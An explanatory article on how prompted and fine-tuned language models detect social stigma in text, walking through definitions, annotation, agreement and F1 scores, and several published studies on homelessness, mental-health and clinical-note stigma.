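# How well prompted language models detect social stigma in text, and where they differ from human annotators

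## What stigma in text is, and how a language model is asked to label it

Social stigma is the devaluing of people because of a trait that others single out, such as being homeless, having a mental illness, living with HIV or using drugs. Much of it appears in writing, including news stories, Reddit threads, transcripts of council meetings and doctors' notes on patients. There is too much of this text for people to read, so researchers, hospitals and city governments have started using large language models, the systems behind products like ChatGPT, to detect stigma. They give the model a text and an instruction, and it labels the text as containing stigma or not. They then evaluate the model by comparing a sample of its labels with labels that people gave to the same texts.

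### What counts as stigma

Much of this work starts from the definition in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, by the sociologists Link and Phelan (2001). In their definition, stigma occurs when people pick out a difference and label it, tie the label to a stereotype, and separate "them" from "us", and the labelled people then lose status and face discrimination. The people doing the labelling must also have the power to cause these harms. Link and Phelan imagine psychiatric patients who call some of their clinicians "pill pushers", think of them as cold and arrogant, and avoid them. The other components are all present, but they do not count this as stigma because the patients have no power to make the clinicians suffer for it.

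Link and Phelan define stigma as a social process, and a single text almost never shows all of it. A Reddit comment can contain a stereotype, for example, without showing whether anyone lost a flat or a job as a result. Annotators (the people who label texts by hand) therefore have to look for signs of stigma. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 470 news excerpts and Reddit posts about six mental health conditions. Their annotators needed only one sign, such as a negative trait attributed to people because of their condition or a demeaning word for them. This is a much lower threshold than Link and Phelan's, yet several of the study's prompts give the model a definition under which the components "occur together". Read literally, that definition would probably exclude most of what the annotators marked.

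*The Lancet Commission on ending stigma and discrimination in mental health* (Thornicroft, Sunkel and colleagues, 2022) sorts stigma into types by where the devaluing happens. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Members of society stereotype, resent or shun the group | "You can't leave a schizophrenic alone with children." |
| Structural | Laws, policies or routines put the group at a disadvantage, intentionally or not | "Applicants with a psychiatric history must wait two extra years for a licence." |
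| Associative | The devaluing spreads to relatives, carers or mental health staff | "With a brother like that, I'd think twice about marrying her." |
| Self | People accept the stereotype and turn it on themselves | "I'm an addict, so I don't deserve a second chance." |

The grammar of the first example is slightly stigmatizing. Link and Phelan point out that people say someone *has* cancer or the flu but *is* "a schizophrenic", as if the illness made them a different kind of person.

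Across these types, texts also differ in whose voice they carry. In expressed stigma, the devaluing comes from the writer or from someone whose act the writer describes: "I'd never rent to an ex-addict." In experienced stigma, the person devalued reports it: "The landlord stopped answering once I mentioned rehab." Baes and colleagues count self-stigma as both, since the writer suffers from the stereotype while repeating it. Of the 87 texts in their set that contain stigma, 62 carry the public type, 24 the self type, six the structural type and one the associative type. Scores on this set are therefore very weak evidence of how well models recognise structural and associative stigma.

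### Why a toxicity filter will not do

Toxicity classifiers flag rude or hostile wording, hate speech classifiers flag attacks on a group, and sentiment classifiers rate the tone of a text as positive or negative. Such tools have existed for years, but they are not designed to detect stigma.

Text can also be stigmatizing when its tone is warm and none of its words are rude, as in this invented sentence: "Those poor souls are like children, really, and somebody kind ought to make their decisions for them." Its speaker ranks a group of adults below everyone else and proposes taking their choices away. Thornicroft and colleagues list this sort of paternalism among the forms of discrimination, under the name "benevolent stigma". In the test set by Baes and colleagues, the annotators assigned pity or condescension to eight texts and dangerousness, the stereotype most people would think of first,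 to seven.

A post can also be hostile, negative and insulting without devaluing anyone for having a mental illness, as in this example: "I told two friends I'm bipolar and the cowards haven't called since. To hell with them." The anger may even do the writer some good, since Thornicroft and colleagues note that righteous anger at other people's prejudice can go with higher self-esteem. Whether such a post should be labelled "stigma" depends on the purpose, so two teams can correctly give it opposite labels. A team looking for stigmatising writers would say no, while Baes and colleagues would say yes and file it under experienced stigma.

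Real posts often mix the two moods. Ranjit, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *OATH-Frames*, had social work experts sort Twitter posts about homelessness into nine kinds of attitude, and the experts gave more than one kind to 54% of the posts. People can feel sorry for homeless people and resent them in the same breath, which a single score for tone cannot express. (Popular sentiment and toxicity classifiers, the same team found, often mislabel the harmful posts.)

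Stigma is also hard to detect in hospital notes, because their wording is mostly restrained. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a note that a patient "claims" to be in severe pain, where the verb suggests that the doctor doesn't believe it. A word that looks stigmatizing can also be harmless. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) mentions a patient with a "junky" cough, where the word describes the cough rather than the patient.

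### One comment, from text to label

Suppose a city wants to know how residents talk about a planned shelter, and this invented comment appears on a local forum:

> I feel for the homeless, I really do. But put them in the old school and it'll be wrecked by Christmas. These people can't look after anything.

People label the text first, using a codebook that defines the categories and gives examples and decision rules. A decision rule settles a type of borderline case in advance. For this comment, a useful rule might be "Sympathy elsewhere in the text does not cancel a negative generalisation." Baes and colleagues have a rule for texts that mention stigma without endorsing it, so that a journalist who criticises attitudes to schizophrenia is not labelled as sharing them. Annotators also practise. Ranjit and colleagues had two trainees label 280 posts that experts had already labelled, and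 continued the training until the trainees reached moderate agreement with the experts.

Suppose two annotators mark the comment as stigmatising, while the third gives more weight to the opening sentence and does not. The researchers need a single answer to compare with the model's, called the reference label or, often, the gold label. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote of three trained annotators, who labelled 1,698 texts about homelessness from ten American cities. Under that rule, the comment counts as stigmatising. Baes and colleagues instead resolved disagreements through discussion.

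A reference label is only what the researchers have agreed to treat as correct. It may have the support of only a majority of annotators. Karr and colleagues' reference labels place 42 texts in the category "not in my backyard", meaning opposition to homeless services nearby, but all three annotators agreed on just four of them. The label can also be wrong. Sethi and colleagues had an addiction specialist recheck 186 hospital notes that a prompted model had flagged, contrary to the reference label, and the specialist agreed with the model on 22.

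Next comes the model. In zero-shot prompting it gets an instruction and the text, with no labelled examples:

> Does the following text stigmatise people who are homeless? Begin your answer with "yes" or "no", then give a one-sentence reason.

A prompt is still zero-shot if the researchers add a definition of stigma or the annotators' decision rules. In few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, they put some labelled examples before the comment. For instance, "They should bus the vagrants out of town" might be labelled yes, and "Volunteers counted 212 people sleeping outside" labelled no. The examples don't change the model itself, so the researchers have to include them again with each new text.

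Prompts that include examples can differ quite a bit. Karr and colleagues supply five texts, each with its complete set of labels. One prompt by Baes and colleagues lists ten sentences that contain stigma but none that the model should leave unflagged.

The model might reply: "Yes. The writer claims that homeless people cannot look after property." A short program reads the first word and stores a 1. This matches the reference label, so the comment counts as a success. If the model instead answers "It depends", someone has to decide whether to ask again, record a no or drop the text. Karr and colleagues guard against this by specifying the exact layout of the reply, which must include answers for 16 categories, from "ask a genuine question" to "harmful generalization". Chen and colleagues mostly ask for a plain yes or no, but in one of their zero-shot set-ups they first have the model write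 out its reasoning, which they then put into a second prompt to get the answer.

### Fine-tuning

The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, in which researchers train the model further on a large number of labelled texts. They adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) so that its guesses move closer to the reference labels. The model can then do the task without a prompt explaining it.

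Fine-tuning requires more labelled text than prompting. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 3,543 labelled sentences from hospital discharge summaries, whereas their largest few-shot prompt held 32. A fine-tuned model also depends on the codebook used to label its training data. If a hospital later decides that "noncompliant" is acceptable, someone has to relabel sentences and train the model again, whereas a user of prompts would edit a line. Sethi and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters with a bare instruction, with guidance on stigmatising language added to the prompt, and after fine-tuning on labelled hospital notes. Using the same model throughout makes the methods easier to compare than in most studies, which change the model and the method together.

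### Counting hits and misses

Each text has a yes-or-no label from the model and another from the reference, so it falls into one of four categories. The counts below are calculated from the scores that Baes and colleagues report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when they simply asked it whether each of their 470 texts contained stigma.

| | Reference: stigma | Reference: no stigma |
|---|---|---|
| Model: stigma | 75 true positives | 192 false positives |
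| Model: no stigma | 12 false negatives | 191 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model labeled correctly, here (75 + 191) / 470, or 57%. It is the most intuitive score, but it can mislead when stigma is the rarer class. A program that always answered "no" would be right on 383 of the 470 texts, an accuracy of 81%, while finding no stigma. The best of the 20 combinations of model and prompt that Baes and colleagues tried reached 78%.

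Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive. For GPT-5.5 it was 75 / (75 + 192), or 28%, so about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. Recall is the share of positive texts that the model flagged, which was 75 / (75 + 12), or 86%.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.42. The ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.57, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, so a model cannot get a good F1 by flagging every text. Papers also report macro-F1 (an unweighted average of several F1 scores), chance-corrected agreement (which discounts matches expected by chance) and the prevalence gap (the share of texts the model flags minus the share the reference flags).

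### Who uses the labels

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but for the people who act on the labels, one kind of error is usually worse than the other. Two non-profits in South Bend, Indiana, are preparing to use Karr and colleagues' system in cities, followed by an outreach campaign against opposition to shelters. For them, a false alarm makes a neighbourhood look more hostile than it is, and officials might give up on a site that residents would have accepted. In a hospital, missing a stigmatising phrase may be worse. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians newly type only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes and copy or import the rest, so a missed phrase can follow a patient from note to note, and patients in the United States can now read those notes. False flags also do harm there, because doctors who expect them may write descriptions too vague to help anyone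 treat the patient. Online, Baes and colleagues worry about flags on advocacy, on people disclosing their own illness and on accounts of having been stigmatised. A forum that hid every flagged post would silence some of the people it meant to protect, and Baes and colleagues warn against using their test set as a stand-alone moderation tool.

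## How agreement between a model and human annotators is scored

Before the South Bend non-profits act on a model's labels, they need to measure how well those labels match the ones people would give. Researchers use at least half a dozen measures of agreement, and the choice of measure can change the score a lot. For one category in the study by Karr and colleagues, agreement among the same three annotators is 0.19 on one standard measure and 0.98 on another.

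That study is a useful example because so much of its data is public. It was first posted in August 2025, and the July 2026 revision includes a count of the annotators' votes for every category. The team, mostly at the University of Notre Dame, searched Reddit threads, posts on X, news stories and transcripts of council meetings for eleven terms, such as "unhoused" and "soup kitchen". They found about 50,000 texts and drew up to 50 for each combination of city and source. Three annotators, a mix of graduate researchers and staff with experience of homelessness policy, practised on about 20 texts per source, then labelled all 1,698 sampled texts in 16 categories without discussing their disagreements.

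The team gave six models the same task. Three are closed models, which run on their owners' servers: GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4 from xAI. The other three are small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer: Llama 3.2 from Meta (3 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba (7 billion) and Phi-4 Mini from Microsoft. The team ran each model both zero-shot and few-shot between May and August 2025. The scores below therefore describe models that are well behind those of late 2026, but the method of calculating the scores still applies.

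### Averaging sixteen scores

Each model gets an F1 score for each of the 16 categories, and most readers want a single number. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the 16 scores. To get micro-F1, researchers first add up the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) of all the categories, then calculate one F1 from the totals. In terms of counts, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

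Here is an invented model that is good at a common category and bad at a rare one.

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common category | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Rare category | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Both together | 91 | 19 | 19 | 0.83 |

The model's micro-F1 is 0.83 and its macro-F1 is (0.90 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.50. If the rare category contains the stigma, 0.83 is a very misleading score to report in an abstract.

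The homelessness texts are similar. "Provide a fact or claim" alone accounts for 32% of positive reference labels. The five categories that the non-profits chose as signs of hostility (rhetorical questions, "not in my backyard", harmful generalisations, judgements about who deserves help, and racism) together account for less than 8%. A high micro-F1 on this set therefore mostly means that a model recognises factual claims, opinions and proposed solutions. Zero-shot GPT-4.1 has a micro-F1 of 61.46 and a macro-F1 of 41.57, both out of 100.

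The most uneven result comes from a Llama model that Karr and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels. On council meetings, it reached a micro-F1 of 72.76, higher than any of the prompted models, but its macro-F1 was 14.93, compared with 37.70 for zero-shot GPT-4.1.

For detecting stigma, then, macro-F1 is the better of the two, but a single text in a rare category can change it noticeably. Only five of the 1,698 texts count as racist. Suppose a model finds two of them with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.57 in that category. Finding a third would raise that to 0.75 and the average over all 16 categories by 1.1 points. That is more than the 1.0-point difference between the two best models, Gemini and GPT-4.1 with examples (44.47 against 43.45).

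None of the news texts counts as racist or as "not in my backyard", so recall for those two categories is zero divided by zero, and their F1 depends on a convention. A common convention is to set it to 0. A flawless model could then reach a macro-F1 of at most 87.5 on the news texts, because two of the 16 scores being averaged would be 0. A lower macro-F1 on news than on Reddit therefore may not mean that news is harder to label.

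### Checking a macro-F1 by hand

Readers can recalculate a macro-F1 whenever a paper also lists the scores for each category, and with this study it was worth doing. The first version gave GPT-4.1 a zero-shot macro-F1 of 75.00 on Reddit, and Llama 64.92. But the category scores in that same version have much lower averages:

- GPT-4.1: the 16 scores add up to 809.1, and 809.1 / 16 = 50.57.
- Llama: the 16 scores add up to 310.7, and 310.7 / 16 = 19.42.

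To average 64.92, Llama's scores would have had to add up to about 1,039.

A different definition of "macro-F1" cannot explain the original figures. Some papers use the term for the average of two scores, one for the texts where a category is present and one for the texts where it is absent. The absent class is usually much easier, so this raises the result. But with 19.42 for the present class, even a perfect 100 for the absent class gives only (19.42 + 100) / 2 = 59.71. Whatever produced the original figures, Karr and colleagues have used 50.57 and 19.42 since January 2026.

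The correction widened the distance between the two models from 10 points to 31 and changed the study's conclusion. In the first version, local models approached the closed ones, but the current version shows a clear gap that labelled examples do not close. The text now gives scores of about 43 for closed models and about 32 for local models when the prompt includes examples, but both figures are still too high. The closed figure leaves out Grok 4, which scored 34, and the local figure is Qwen's score alone, while Llama and Phi-4 Mini both scored 23. The averages across all three models in each group are 41 for closed models and 26 for local ones.

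### Correcting for luck

Another weakness of F1, which averaging can't fix, is that a program can get a high score without using the text at all. In the reference labels, 83% of the texts contain a fact or claim. A program that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1 on that category, which gives an F1 of 0.91. The same program would get an F1 of 0.05 on "not in my backyard", where 2.5% of the texts are positive.

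Chance-corrected measures deal with this by estimating how often two labellers would match by luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa. Take two annotators, A and B, and let *P*o be the share of texts on which they agree. A says yes to a share *p*A of the texts and B to a share *p*B. If neither paid any attention to the content, they would both say yes on *p*A × *p*B of the texts and both say no on (1 − *p*A) × (1 − *p*B). The sum of the two is the agreement expected by chance, *P*e. Kappa is the amount by which they beat chance, divided by the most they could have beaten it by:

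κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck.

The "racist" category is a hard case. Any two annotators agree on 98.3% of the texts, which looks superb. But they hardly ever say yes. Of the 5,094 votes in this category (three annotators times 1,698 texts), 55 are positive, or 1.08%. People who said yes that rarely would almost always match by accident:

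*P*e = 0.0108² + 0.9892² = 0.9786

κ = (0.9827 − 0.9786) / (1 − 0.9786) = 0.19

Karr and colleagues report an even lower kappa of 0.10, which they label a mean, whereas the calculation above pools all the votes. They also report a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa of 0.97. For this they set *P*e to 0.5, as if yes and no were equally common, so the formula becomes 2 × 0.983 − 1 = 0.97. Statisticians call very high agreement with very low kappa the prevalence paradox.

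The study attributes the low kappa to the rarity of the category, and says that annotators agree it is rare, "not that it is ambiguous". The votes don't really support this. Of the 47 texts that at least one annotator marked as racist, 42 were marked by only one annotator and 3 by all three. When one annotator called a text racist, a second one picked at random agreed 20% of the time. Nearly all of the 98.3% agreement comes from texts that nobody marked.

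Kappa is still open to a serious objection, because it can fall when a category is rare even if the annotators are just as accurate. If two annotators each make random mistakes on 1% of texts, their kappa is 0.96 when half the texts contain stigma, but 0.49 when 1% do. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how good the annotators are, and the statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of positive votes. The idea is that an even split of votes suggests a lot of guessing, and a lopsided split very little. For the "racist" category, the chance term falls from 0.9786 under kappa to 0.0214 under AC1, and AC1 is 0.98.

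The kappa of 0.49 is still a concern for anyone using the labels, because when each annotator mislabels 1% of texts and only 1% of texts contain stigma, half of each annotator's positive labels are wrong.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*o / *D*e, where *D*o is the share of label pairs on the same text that differ, and *D*e is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the texts. Researchers can use it with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with ordered scales, such as mild to severe. When the labels are yes-or-no and none are missing, alpha is almost identical to a kappa calculated from pooled votes, and on the "racist" category it is also 0.19.

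The table below applies these measures to five of the categories, using the published vote counts.

| Category | Texts with a majority for yes | Pairs of labels that agree | Alpha | AC1 | Chance that a second annotator confirms a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 5 | 98.3% | 0.19 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Not in my backyard | 42 | 93.2% | 0.19 | 0.93 | 22% |
| Ask a genuine question | 112 | 93.9% | 0.53 | 0.93 | 57% |
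| Harmful generalization | 117 | 87.0% | 0.27 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Solutions/interventions | 677 | 61.9% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 53% |

"Not in my backyard" and "ask a genuine question" have nearly the same raw agreement and the same AC1. But annotators can recognise a genuine question together, and they mostly can't do that with opposition to a shelter. Alpha separates the two categories and AC1 does not, so a study of rare stigma that reports only AC1 leaves out what its readers most need. The last column is probably the easiest to explain to a city official. (For harmful generalisations the study itself lists a kappa of 0.48, which is hard to square with its own vote counts.)

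### Comparing people with a vote they took part in

Researchers often want a human score to compare with the model's, and the obvious way to get one is to compare each annotator with the majority vote. Karr and colleagues do this for every category. For "solutions/interventions", a randomly chosen annotator's kappa with the majority vote is 0.53 on council meetings and 0.63 on Reddit and X, but the kappa they report between annotators is 0.24.

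The difference arises because the annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. With three annotators, one differs from the majority only when the other two both vote the other way.

If all three annotators tossed coins instead of reading the text, there would be eight equally likely outcomes. The coins would all match in two of them, and one annotator would be outvoted in the other six. Each annotator would therefore be outvoted in two of the eight and agree with the majority 75% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so each annotator's kappa with the majority would be (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, even though the kappa between any two annotators would be 0. Kappas of 0.53 to 0.63 are only modestly above that 0.5 baseline.

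Scoring a model and individual annotators against the annotators' majority label favors the annotators, because each annotator's vote helps decide the majority and the model's does not. If three annotators chose between two labels by flipping fair coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. A model that also chose at random would match it only half the time, for a kappa of 0, and would wrongly appear much worse than the annotators. Holding out each annotator in turn, and comparing both that person and the model with the remaining annotators, removes this advantage.

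### The prevalence gap

The South Bend partners mainly want to follow trends, such as whether opposition to a shelter rises after a council vote. For that they need the total to be right more than they need each label to be right. The prevalence gap, the model's share of positive texts minus the reference's, measures the error in the total. True positives count on both sides and drop out, which leaves:

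gap = (FP − FN) / number of texts

A positive gap means that the model overcounts a category. On "not in my backyard", pooled over prompts with and without examples, the gap is +4.0 points for GPT-4.1 and +27.4 for Qwen. Qwen's gap is about seven times as large, although the models' average macro-F1 scores with examples are much closer, at 43 for GPT-4.1 and 32 for Qwen. Even 4 points is large against a reference share of 2.5%, so GPT-4.1 reports about two and a half times as much opposition as the annotators found.

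The formula also has an obvious loophole, since false positives and false negatives can cancel. Take 1,000 invented texts, of which 100 contain stigma.

| | TP | FP | FN | Share labelled positive | Gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |

Model B flags exactly the right number of texts, but it is wrong about nine of every ten it flags. A city that used it only to count texts might be satisfied until the mix of texts changed and the false positives and false negatives no longer cancelled out. A forum that used it to hide posts would do harm immediately, because most of the posts it hid would contain no stigma.

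Karr and colleagues ran their own texts through a classifier that Ranjit's team had released with OATH-Frames, and it behaved much like Model B. Its gap on judgements about who deserves help was only +0.5 points, but the published precision and recall show that it flagged 32 texts, 6 of them correctly, and missed 17 of the 23 it should have flagged.

### How sure the numbers are

All these scores would change somewhat with a different sample of texts. Researchers usually estimate how much with a bootstrap. They draw 1,698 texts at random from the 1,698 they have, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the score on this new set and repeat the process many times (2,000 for some of the gaps in this study). The range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

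If a text counts as "not in my backyard" when at least three of the six zero-shot models give it that label, the gap is +5.7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 7.0. The interval is fairly narrow because all 1,698 texts contribute to it. Recall depends only on the 42 truly positive texts, so a model that found half of them would have an interval from about 35% to 65%, which is too wide to rank most models.

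A bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from which texts were sampled. Choices about how to combine labels can change the result much more. The gap of +5.7 becomes +21.0 if a text counts when at least one model labels it yes, and −2.6 if all six must agree. The choice of reference label can also reverse the sign. On Reddit, the six models together overcount opposition by 10.9 points when the reference requires two of the three annotators, and undercount it by 5.3 points when one annotator is enough. Both results are valid, but a city would correct its estimate in opposite directions depending on which one it used.

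### Could the model take an annotator's place?

None of these scores comes with a pass mark. An F1 of 0.6 might be poor for a category on which people agree, and excellent for one on which they don't. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. It requires at least three annotators and a random sample of 50 to 100 texts. With 100 texts and three invented annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, it goes like this:

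1. Set Ana aside. For each text, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as Ana.
2. Credit the model with every text on which its share is at least as high as Ana's, and credit Ana by the same rule. On a tie, both get the credit. Suppose the model does better on 5 texts, Ana does better on 7, and they tie on 88. The model then has 93% and Ana 95%.
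3. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because hiring Ana costs more than running the model. With an allowance of 10 points, the model has to beat 85%. A paired t-test shows whether its 93% is above that by more than luck would explain. Here the p-value is about 0.012, so on its own this comparison counts as a win.
4. Do the same with Ben and then with Cleo. Three tests give luck three chances, so apply a correction (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure) that keeps the expected share of false wins to 5%. If the p-values for Ben and Cleo are 0.004 and 0.20, the model still beats Ana and Ben after the correction.
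5. Divide the wins by the number of annotators. Two out of three is at least half, so the model passes.

To compare several models, Calderon and colleagues average each model's percentages from step 2. This average is the probability that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

The model in this example was slightly worse than Ana but passed because of the allowance, as intended. A larger allowance makes the test easier, so the team should fix the number in advance and publish it. The test assumes that the annotators are the sort of people the team would otherwise hire, and that their shared view is the right target. If all three overlook the same kind of stigma, a model that overlooks it too will do well. Some researchers reject the idea of a single target.

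Rare categories are a bigger problem for the basic version. On the votes for "not in my backyard", a program that always answers "no" would do worse than a given annotator only on the 4 texts that all three marked. It would do better on the texts that only that annotator marked, about 45 per annotator, and tie on the rest. With an allowance of 10 points, it would beat all three annotators and pass without finding a single hostile post. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which stigma researchers will nearly always need.

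The test covered ten datasets, six models and four ways of prompting. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. This count is generous, since the models had up to 24 chances to pass on each dataset.

The original test also requires the same annotators to label every text. That holds for the 1,698 homelessness texts but not for most crowdsourced data, where each worker labels only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human labels for each text and replaces one at random with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement, and repeats this over many bootstrap samples. The model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) increases by no more than 10%, the default limit, in about 95% of the samples.

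Because alpha corrects for chance, the program that always says "no" should do worse here. Replacing one of three annotators with it on the "not in my backyard" votes would lower alpha from 0.19 to about 0.09. Disagreement would rise by 13%, so the program fails at the default margin. However, Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that there is little shared judgement for a model to match. Human agreement on this category, the one the South Bend partners care about most, is just under that threshold, so strictly speaking the test should not be used on it.

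Their results are also less encouraging than the earlier nine out of ten. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or 95 with the best prompt for each pairing. Success depended mainly on the task, so passing on hate speech, for example, is poor evidence that a model would pass on stigma. A model can also pass while consistently disagreeing with a small group of annotators, which for stigma might be the people who have experienced it. For such cases, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group.

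### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score to use | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| If the model flags a text, is it right? How much does it miss? | Precision and recall for that category | The number of positive texts, and an interval |
| Which model copes best with all the categories, including rare ones? | Macro-F1 | The score for each category, so that readers can check the average |
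| How well does a model do on the bulk of the labels? | Micro-F1 | The share of positives that comes from each category |
| Do people share an idea of this category? | Kappa or alpha between annotators | The vote counts |
| Would the model distort how common the category looks? | Prevalence gap | Precision and recall, because errors can cancel |
| Could the model stand in for one more annotator? | Alternative annotator test, in a version suited to rare labels | The allowance, and the agreement among the annotators |

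## Two views: prompting a general model, or training one on labelled text

Researchers mostly use these scores to choose between two methods. Some prompt a general model, reasoning that its training text already includes so much discussion of addiction, homelessness and mental illness that a good instruction is enough. Others fine-tune a model, often a much smaller one. They argue that every codebook defines stigma slightly differently, and that a model can learn a particular definition more exactly from thousands of labelled texts than from a page of instructions.

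Both approaches have produced scores above 90%. But many of those scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose and labelled their texts, so they are harder to compare than they look.

### The case for prompting

Labelled text is expensive, especially in hospitals, where annotators need enough clinical knowledge to tell a judgement of the patient from an observation. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a prompt can replace most of this labelled text. They used 5,043 sentences from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. Each sentence contains a word that often carries stigma, such as "noncompliant" or "agitated", and the annotators decided whether it portrayed the patient's behaviour negatively. They agreed unusually well, with an average kappa above 0.9.

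The licence for the data ruled out sending it to GPT-4 or Claude, so the team tested five open models with at most 9 billion parameters. They tried four prompts without labelled examples:

| Prompt | Average F1 of the five models |
|---|---|
| A bare yes-or-no question | 0.746 |
| Reason step by step, then answer | 0.775 |
| List clues, reason from them, then answer | 0.794 |
| Five signs of stigmatising language, plus the suspect word to judge | 0.838 |

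Google's Gemma-2 did best with the last prompt, scoring 0.858. Textual entailment is an older way to classify text without labelled examples. It uses a smaller model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, to estimate whether "this is stigmatising" follows from the sentence. The best entailment model scored 0.723.

The entailment model is a weak baseline. Since 64% of the sentences are stigmatising, a program that flagged every one of them would have an F1 of 0.78, which is higher than the entailment model's score and the prompted models' average with either of the two simplest prompts. Gemma-2's 0.858 is clearly better, but it depends on experts having already listed the suspect words.

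Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised the scores further. Chen and colleagues compared this approach with SetFit, a method that trains a small model to place sentences with the same label close together, then fits a simple classifier on top. They gave both methods the same number of labels.

| Labelled sentences | Prompted Llama-3 (8B), F1 | Best SetFit model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.874 | 0.721 |
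| 16 | 0.892 | 0.735 |
| 32 | 0.901 | 0.802 |

RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, reached 0.931 after fine-tuning on 3,543 sentences. Prompting Llama-3 came within 0.03 of that score with less than 1% as many labels. About 5% of RoBERTa's flags were false alarms, compared with roughly 14% of Llama-3's, but RoBERTa missed 9% of the stigmatising sentences and Llama-3 missed only 6%. A hospital that mainly wants to stop stigmatising phrases from spreading through the record could reasonably choose prompting.

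The exact figures may be unreliable. If 64% of the sentences are stigmatising, the best entailment model's precision and recall imply an accuracy of 64%, but the study reports 74%. The large gaps between methods are probably real, but a gap of 0.03 might disappear if the scores were recalculated. The team also used 30 labelled sentences to choose the wording and layout of the "zero-shot" prompts, so even these depended on some labelled data.

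The same study found that recall varied less between patient groups with prompting than with fine-tuning. In the average fine-tuned model, recall for the age group furthest from the median group differed from it by 7.7 points, and the gap for race was 4.6 points. For prompted models, these gaps were at most 1.0 and 1.3 points. This difference could matter a lot, because a tool with lower recall for some patients leaves more stigma in their notes. However, the gaps for prompted models are almost too small to be plausible. The dataset has only 69 stigmatising sentences about Asian patients, and with so few, chance alone would typically move recall by about four points.

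Prompts should also be quicker to update when a codebook changes. Sethi and colleagues gave their prompted Llama-3 the 14 entries of a US National Institute on Drug Abuse guideline on addiction language, whereas fine-tuning took about six hours on eight graphics processors, not counting the labelling. But none of these studies changed a codebook partway through and measured how well each method performed afterwards.

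### Reasons that people can check

A prompted model can also explain its labels. Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2024), in *Words Matter*, used this to study how people on Reddit talk about drug users. To find stigma from outsiders, they chose four forums that are not about drugs, including two for doctors and nurses. They used two OpenAI models to narrow about 1.5 million posts to 16,277 that mention drugs. They labelled 200 of these by hand, repeating the process until their agreement (kappa) reached 0.67, and had GPT-4 Turbo label the rest. Whenever the model flagged stigma directed at drug users, it also had to identify the words that labelled, stereotyped, separated or discriminated against them. They found 3,207 stigmatising posts, and for those directed at drug users, readers can look up the words the model gave as evidence.

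The study's F1 of 0.86 is for the earlier step of deciding whether a post mentions drugs at all, and the kappa of 0.67 measures agreement between people. Neither number measures how well GPT-4 Turbo recognises stigma.

An unusual use of prompting produced a much higher score. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, looked for stigma in AI-written text in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*. They described fictional people, some with a mental illness, to eight language models and asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to have this person marry into the family. The models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. One accepted a woman with depression because her illness was treatable, which implies that an untreatable illness would have been a good reason to turn her away.

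Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then judged the reasoning, marking stigmatising passages and giving each a type and a severity from 1 to 5. On 100 examples, it made 98 correct marks and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 9, for an F1 of 0.933.

The team's method of checking the judge probably raised this score. Two clinicians reviewed the judge's marks, severity ratings and short explanations instead of labelling the examples blind. People who see a plausible answer first may accept it more readily, and may overlook a passage that nobody has highlighted. A severity rating counted as correct if it was within one point of the clinicians' own. Another problem is that the judge, Opus 4.5, was also one of the eight models tested. On a control case, a person with everyday worries, it received 18 marks for stigma, while the other models in the main comparison received 40 to 58. Opus 4.5 may well deserve the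 better result, but the result would be more convincing if the judge came from a different company.

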